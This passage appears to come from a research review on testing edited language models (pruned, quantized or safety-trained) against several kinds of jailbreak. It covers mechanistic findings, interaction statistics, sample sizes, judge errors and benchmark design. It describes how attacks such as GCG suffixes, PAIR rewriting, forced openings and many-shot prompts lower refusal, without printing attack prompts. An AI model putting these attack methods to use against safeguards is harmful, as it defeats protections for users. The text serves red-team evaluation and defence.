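The pruned models also refused more often, including on some harmless questions about finance, so extra refusal could account for part of the drop in harmfulness scores. To check this, Orgad and colleagues also removed the models' ability to refuse and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The scores still fell sharply, and the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. In the opposite experiment, removing weights that support refusal left the ability to write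 harmful answers intact.

Many-shot jailbreaking on Llama is the main exception. After pruning, its score fell by only 44% with the longest prompt, and with shorter prompts it sometimes didn't fall at all. The examples in the prompt might partly restore the pruned model's ability to write harmful answers, as fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely did in another test by Orgad and colleagues. The model might also be copying harmful text from the prompt, though the judge they chose also scores how specifically a reply answers the request.

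Orgad and colleagues say that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because writing any answer also requires general language skills. The result for many-shot jailbreaking shows that these weights aren't equally necessary for every attack and model. Still, attacks that affect refusal differently may rely on largely the same weights to produce the harmful answer. Damaging those weights could weaken most of these attacks at once, while changing how the model decides to refuse could affect them unequally.

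### Which results conflict

Some of the apparent disagreements arise because researchers intervened at different stages. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) covers forced openings, where the attacker's words come after the prompt and so can't change how the model has already represented the request. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding the harmfulness direction back during the reply raised refusals from at most 7% to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions. Adding it over the first half of the reply restored refusal in 42% of cases, compared with 6% for the second half.

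Kwon also tested a version of the model without safety training. It depended on the supplied opening in a similar way, so forced openings seem to work mostly through language models' general tendency to continue a text. GCG acts slightly earlier, on the formatting tokens before the reply. Some rewritten requests act earlier still. In the traces that Chua and colleagues recorded in Llama, PAIR weakened the harmfulness signal by the end of the request. These findings are consistent with each other and with the evidence that most attacks later rely on shared weights to write the answer.

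Studies also disagree less than they seem to about whether harm signals survive an attack. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks usually lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt. Yin and colleagues emphasise that such signals persist, but they also measured a decline. Under attack, average refusal-related activity in the middle layers fell by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3, though it did not disappear. This average ignores sign, so it counts activity against refusal along with activity for it.

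The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal does not explain success well either. Ball and colleagues found that one role-play template worked on 97% of requests to Qwen while changing the signal relatively little. They call this evidence correlational and suggest that jailbreaks may also succeed in other ways.

Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks work through a similar internal mechanism, while Kirch and colleagues suggest that they exploit distinct features that don't overlap. These broader conclusions conflict, but the experiments are compatible if different features of a prompt lower the same refusal margin. A single push toward refusal could then stop many attacks, even though a probe trained on some of them fails on others. This explanation is not yet established, because the shared baseline could explain much of the transfer between vectors, and a misplaced cutoff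 could explain many of the probes' failures.

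## How to test an edited model against several kinds of attack

Few published experiments test an edited model against every main kind of jailbreak with the same requests, judge and search effort. In the basic design, a researcher sends the same harmful requests to the original model and the edited one under five conditions: no attack, a template attack, a gradient-optimized attack, a search-based attack and a multi-turn attack. The researcher then compares the ten attack success rates (ASRs) to see whether the edit changed some more than others.

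### Measuring the interaction

For two attacks A and B, the interaction is a difference of differences. If p is an ASR,

I = [p(edited, A) − p(original, A)] − [p(edited, B) − p(original, B)]

An interaction of 20 points means the edit added 20 more successes per 100 requests under attack A than under attack B. The log-odds version replaces each p with ln(p / (1 − p)) and is the better test of a shared threshold. A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so researchers often add 0.5 to each count of successes and failures.

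Which attack changed more can depend on which of the two scales you use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and a set of templates, using 200 HarmBench requests and ten runs of each attack. The table shows two cases of further training and one comparison between two sizes of the same model. The figures in brackets are changes in log-odds.

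| Comparison | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before and after its last training stage | 52% → 54% (+0.1) | 75% → 79% (+0.2) | 67% → 90% (+1.5) |
| Qwen3 4B, before and after extra safety training | 36% → 67% (+1.3) | 98% → 75% (−2.8) | 86% → 83% (−0.2) |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B versions | 81% → 73% (−0.5) | 97% → 97% (0) | 98% → 94% (−1.1) |

The last row compares model sizes rather than edits, but it shows the problem. The larger Qwen2.5 gained more resistance to GCG than to templates when measured in percentage points (8 points against 4), but less when measured in log-odds. Percentage points show how many more requests would succeed in practice, and log-odds help test explanations, so a study should report both.

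In the other two rows, the interaction has the same sign on both scales, although for Qwen3, GCG's success changed more in percentage points and PAIR's changed more in log-odds. Tulu 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, raised the success of templates by 23 points and that of GCG by 2, an interaction of 21 points (rough interval 9 to 33). Qwen3's extra safety training raised GCG's success by 31 points and lowered PAIR's by 23, an interaction of 54 points (interval about 43 to 65). Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings don't resemble. Both contrasts also appeared on JailbreakBench, though the two benchmarks share some requests.

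### How many requests the test needs

An ASR near 50%, measured on n requests, has a variance of 0.25/n. If the four rates in an interaction are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error is

SE(I) = √(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. At the usual 5% significance level, that requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors:

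smallest detectable interaction ≈ 2.8/√n

With 100 requests, the size of JailbreakBench, the smallest detectable interaction is 28 percentage points. With 200 requests, it is 20 points. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes 784 requests, more than HarmBench contains.

On the log-odds scale, the standard error of the interaction is 4/√n when all four success rates are near 50%, so 100 requests can detect an interaction of about 1.1. Precision is worse when the rates are close to 0% or 100%. If all four are near 5%, detecting the same interaction takes about five times as many requests. It therefore helps to choose requests and attack strengths for which attacks on the original model have intermediate success rates.

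Five conditions also allow ten pairwise comparisons. With 100 requests, a standard correction for ten tests raises the smallest detectable interaction from 28 points to about 36. Choosing one main comparison before collecting the data avoids most of this increase.

Using the same requests in every condition makes the test more sensitive. Let y be 1 if an attack succeeds on a request and 0 if it fails. Each request then has its own interaction,

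d = [y(edited, A) − y(original, A)] − [y(edited, B) − y(original, B)]

The average of d over all requests is I, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d. Some requests are easy under every attack and others are hard, so the four outcomes for a request tend to be correlated. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ and all the rates are near 50%, then

s² = 1 − ρ

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of requests needed for a 10-point interaction, from 784 to 392.

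Pairing also helps measure the change under a single attack. When Kaya compared the 4-bit Llama with its original on 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 prompts stopped working and 13 started working. Analyzing these pairs gives about the same precision as using three times as many prompts without pairing. Pairing may help less with attacks that run a new search on each model, because each search adds some chance variation.

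### Equal search effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that an ASR means little unless we know how much effort the attack took. They count the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, including those of the judge, and plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations spent. On the final version of Tulu 3, reaching a 50% success rate took about 26 trillion operations per request with templates, 72 trillion with PAIR and 504 trillion with GCG, which evaluates many candidate suffixes at every step.

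These curves can show differences that a single budget would hide. PAIR succeeded more often on the safety-trained Qwen3 than on the original when the budget was small, but less often when it was larger. Someone who stopped the attacks early would have concluded that the training made both PAIR and GCG more effective, so researchers should report ASRs at several budgets.

Equal computation isn't always the right standard for comparing two models. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest raised the computation needed for 50% success 20-fold under GCG but only 2.8-fold under templates. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes many times more computation even if the model is no harder to attack. The computation for a template attempt grows less because part of it goes to running the judge, which stays the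 same size. Most of the contrast between the two attacks therefore comes from the computation per attempt. An edit that skips layers would also reduce the computation per step without necessarily changing refusal. To study the edit's effect on refusal, researchers should keep the number of steps, retries and restarts equal, and report the computation separately.

The GCG results also come from searches of ten steps, whereas a full search usually takes hundreds. If it ran longer, GCG might succeed on most requests against both versions of Qwen3, which would shrink the 31-point difference. Limits matter for multi-turn attacks too, and Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of these attacks changed when all had equal limits.

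Attacks that fit their text to a model need four measurements:

| Prompts made for | Tested on the original | Tested on the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | repeated attack | transferred attack |
| Edited model | reverse transfer | re-run attack |

If the transferred attack fails and the re-run attack succeeds, the old prompts were fitted to the original model. If both fail, running the new prompts on the original model (the reverse transfer) can help show why. If they fail there too, that suggests the new search was weak, perhaps because the edit made gradients less useful. If they work there, that suggests the edited model is harder to break.

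The attack needs to be repeated because a search usually stops at its first success, which may have been lucky. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) describes prompts that worked in only 5 of 10 further attempts on the model they were made for. Without this check, some of an edited model's apparent resistance could be ordinary variation between attempts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also transferred GCG suffixes from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to Qwen3 8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests, and the success rate levelled off as the search on the small model continued. The researchers didn't run a new search against Qwen3 8B, so it is unclear how much of the failure occurred because the suffixes were optimized for a different model.

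### Variation between runs

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much attack success rates (ASRs) vary when the attack and the model stay the same. They ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, against five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each attack from five random starting points. The ASR varied between starting points by up to 20 percentage points for most combinations, and by up to 50 for Best-of-N with the larger of two judge models.

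These results would probably vary less in a larger test. The paper gives the number of requests as ten in one place and 1,000 in another, but ten is more plausible because the requests are a subset of JailbreakBench's 100. With ten requests, one changed result would move the attack success rate by ten percentage points. Results for PAIR and TAP varied less than those for Best-of-N. The study did not include GCG.

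More runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. If each request has R runs in every condition, the variance of the measured interaction is approximately

Var(I) = (b + w/R)/n

where b is the variation between requests and w is the variation between runs on the same request. More runs reduce only the second term, while more requests reduce both. With enough computing time for 300 searches per condition, one search on each of 300 requests is therefore more precise than three searches on each of 100. Some repeats are still necessary to estimate w. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend at least three starting points for an accurate ASR.

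They also had the judge assess each prompt ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. They conclude that single verdicts overstate success, but the stricter rule can also understate it. A judge that recognises a truly harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row with a probability of only

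0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The measured ASR depends heavily on the judge's temperature, which controls how random its verdicts are. Under the ten-verdict rule, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Crescendo's ASR from 86% to 32%. At 0, the judge gave the same verdict every time, so the number of verdicts no longer mattered. This makes the measurement repeatable, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't always make its replies repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were identical 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's were identical only 58.5% of the time. This matters for models fine-tuned through a provider's service, because outsiders can't control how those models run.

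### Judges that fail on one kind of attack

If an automatic judge is less accurate under one attack than another, it can make an edit appear to affect resistance to the two attacks differently when it doesn't. In *UniComp*, von Rad and colleagues compared a small harmfulness classifier with their own labels on 100 replies. The classifier matched their labels on 91% of all replies but on only 61.5% of the replies to jailbreaks. These percentages imply that only 13 replies were to jailbreaks and that the classifier got five of them wrong, so its accuracy on such replies is very uncertain.

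The classifier wrongly marked a refusal as harmful because the model had replaced letters with digits and symbols, as instructed. It also marked some harmful answers as safe when they had no punctuation or were wrapped in JSON. Von Rad and colleagues advise caution about absolute jailbreak rates but expect comparisons between models to be less affected, since the same classifier rates every model.

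That defence works only in part. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of true successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. If the true ASR is p, the measured rate is

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

When an edit changes the true rate by Δp, the measured change is therefore

measured change = (s − f)·Δp

Suppose a judge labels both successful and failed attacks with 91% accuracy when the requests are plain, but with 61.5% accuracy when they are disguised. If s is the share of successful attacks it labels successful and f is the share of failed attacks it labels successful, then s − f is 0.82 for plain requests and 0.23 for disguised ones. If an edit raised the true success rate of each by 20 points, the measured rises would be about 16.4 and 4.6 points. This would create a false interaction of roughly 12 points between the edit and the type of request, even though the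 same judge rated both models. The error could be larger if the edit also changed the style of the replies.

Measured success rates can also be wrong when an attack rewrites the request. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave their judge the final attack prompt instead of the original request. In their own example of a successful PAIR attack, the rewriting had turned a question about illegal downloads into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge classified the harmless answer as a jailbreak. PAIR's success rates in the study may therefore be too high, which makes the 54-point interaction on Qwen3 less certain. This error is less likely to affect the comparison between GCG and templates because both usually preserve the original request.

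A judge should therefore see the original request, and people should check a sample of replies from every combination of model and attack without knowing which model wrote them. The compressed Vicuna shows why this check is needed, since the interaction was −37 points when human readers scored the replies and −16 points when a GPT judge did. With enough human labels to estimate s and f for each combination, researchers can correct the measured rates.

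### Controls for the edit

Even a well-measured interaction doesn't show what caused it. Four further comparisons help.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A nearly lossless copy | the normal instability of individual replies |
| Random edits of equal size | an effect that any disturbance of that size would have |
| Benign requests written like jailbreaks | refusal of a style instead of harmful content |
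| Harmless tasks in the attack's format | loss of the ability to follow the attack |

For quantization, the nearly lossless copy can be an 8-bit version, as in Kaya's study. For steering, it could be the same vector applied at very low strength. If this copy shows an interaction as large as the real edit's, the result is probably noise.

The test needs enough randomly edited copies of the model to show the range of effects that random edits can have. If the real edit were no different from 19 random ones, its interaction would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20 in absolute value. Kaya tested six random copies for each of two models, which is useful for estimating an average effect but too few for a test at the 5% level by this ranking method.

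The benign requests should use the same templates or search methods as the harmful ones. If an edited model refuses both harmful and benign requests more often in a role play, it has become more likely to refuse role play in general. This may still reduce jailbreaks, but it also makes the model refuse more legitimate users.

General measures of quality can't replace tests of the abilities each attack relies on. A model might keep its score on a knowledge test but lose the ability to decode a message or follow a long conversation. Testers could check for such losses with harmless tasks, such as decoding a message, staying in a role, or writing detailed instructions.

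Quality measures also can't show whether a model still refuses. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied eleven models with quantized KV caches. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

### What existing benchmarks provide

Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to compare attacks and models, and used it to test 18 attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench specifies what attackers may do and provides a trained classifier that agrees with human judgement about as well as GPT-4 does. It sorts its requests by subject and form, with separate groups for requests that depend on context, involve copyrighted text or include images.

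JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, uses a fixed set of 100 harmful requests and specifies the attacker's assumed access, the system prompts, the chat templates and the scoring method. It also has a public leaderboard and a growing collection of attack prompts. A fixed chat template matters for edited models because missing formatting markers can change refusal behavior, just as an edit can. This probably happened in Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiments.

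These standards remove many accidental differences between studies, but researchers must still decide how to compare a model with its edited copy. The stored prompts make transferred attacks easy to test, but an edited model may look safer than it is unless researchers also search for new attacks against it. Neither benchmark's standard procedure includes a nearly lossless copy, random edits or an interaction score.

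*TamperBench* (2026) comes closer for altered models. It provides standard tests for harmless and malicious fine-tuning, and measures both harmful compliance and general ability after each change. It mainly compares kinds of tampering and defences against them, so it does not replace testing one edit against several kinds of jailbreak.

### Reducing the cost

A full version of this design would take more computing time than many laboratories have, and few teams could justify running it for every compressed copy they release. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes twenty minutes per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 784 requests on two models would take about 520 processor-hours. Three runs would take almost 1,600 hours, and adding 19 random edits would bring the total to more than 16,000.

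Testing only one attack would save most of this work if its result predicted the results of the others. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that it might. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained in an attempt to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six forms of tampering, including fine-tuning, pruning and changes to activations.

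When one prompt attack recovered more knowledge from a model, the others usually did too, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Results from pruning and harmless fine-tuning also predicted how well prompt attacks would work. The stronger of two kinds of harmful fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private UK AI Security Institute attack, which most of the researchers couldn't see, on 60 of the 65. Tampering with a model could therefore give a cautious estimate of how well it would resist an unfamiliar prompt attack.

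The high correlations Che and colleagues found are limited evidence that a single attack can stand in for several kinds of jailbreak. They changed PAIR so that it wrote one suffix for all questions, which made it much more like GCG than PAIR usually is. They measured answers to multiple-choice biology questions instead of refusals. Many of the 65 models were successive stages of the same training run, so the correlations may partly reflect how far the training had progressed.

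Even a high correlation leaves room for interactions. GCG and AutoPrompt, both gradient-optimized, had a correlation of 0.88. If one attack's result predicts another's with correlation r, the typical error is

√(1 − r²)

times the spread between models. For r = 0.88, that is 47% of the spread. Two attacks can therefore agree well about which models are generally weak and still disagree about what a particular edit did.

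Che and colleagues also compared nine versions of Llama 3 8B on jailbreaks. They found no clear relationship between tampering and success under the five prompt attacks, but tampering predicted success under Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. Neither result is strong, because they tested so few models.

Che and colleagues' results help in choosing a smaller set of tests. The groups of three attacks that best predicted a model's worst result usually combined different kinds of attack, and all of the top five included some form of tampering. Because they searched every possible group, the best ones may predict less well on new models. Still, a second gradient-optimized attack would probably add less than a search-based or multi-turn one.

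A smaller study can use most of its requests for tests that take little compute. Researchers could send about 400 requests to the original model, the edited model and the controls, both plainly and in several templates. They need several because the same edit can change a model's resistance to two templates very differently, as happened when Hasan and colleagues pruned Llama 2. Replaying stored GCG and PAIR prompts for the same requests would take little extra compute.

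For the compute-heavy searches, testers could then run one gradient-optimized, one search-based and one multi-turn attack on a random subset of 150 requests, against only the original and edited models. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 processor-hours for a short GCG run on 200 requests, compared with half an hour to an hour for PAIR or templates. A short search could show whether a longer one is worthwhile, but its attack success rate should not be treated as the result of a full search.

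Even smaller audits can be useful for other purposes. Xu and colleagues use 20 prompts to diagnose why cache quantization damages refusal in a particular model and to choose a repair. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one processor. Comparing attacks needs a larger sample because, by the earlier formula, a test with 20 unpaired requests could detect only an interaction of about 63 points or more.

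With 150 requests, rates near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes, the reduced design could detect an interaction of about 16 points, so it could find one as large as the 21 points in Tulu 3. If the measured interaction were zero, its interval would still run from about −11 to +11 points. Researchers who care about smaller differences would need to extend the searches to more requests. They should decide in advance when to extend and when to stop, because repeatedly checking the result and stopping when it becomes significant produces too many false findings.
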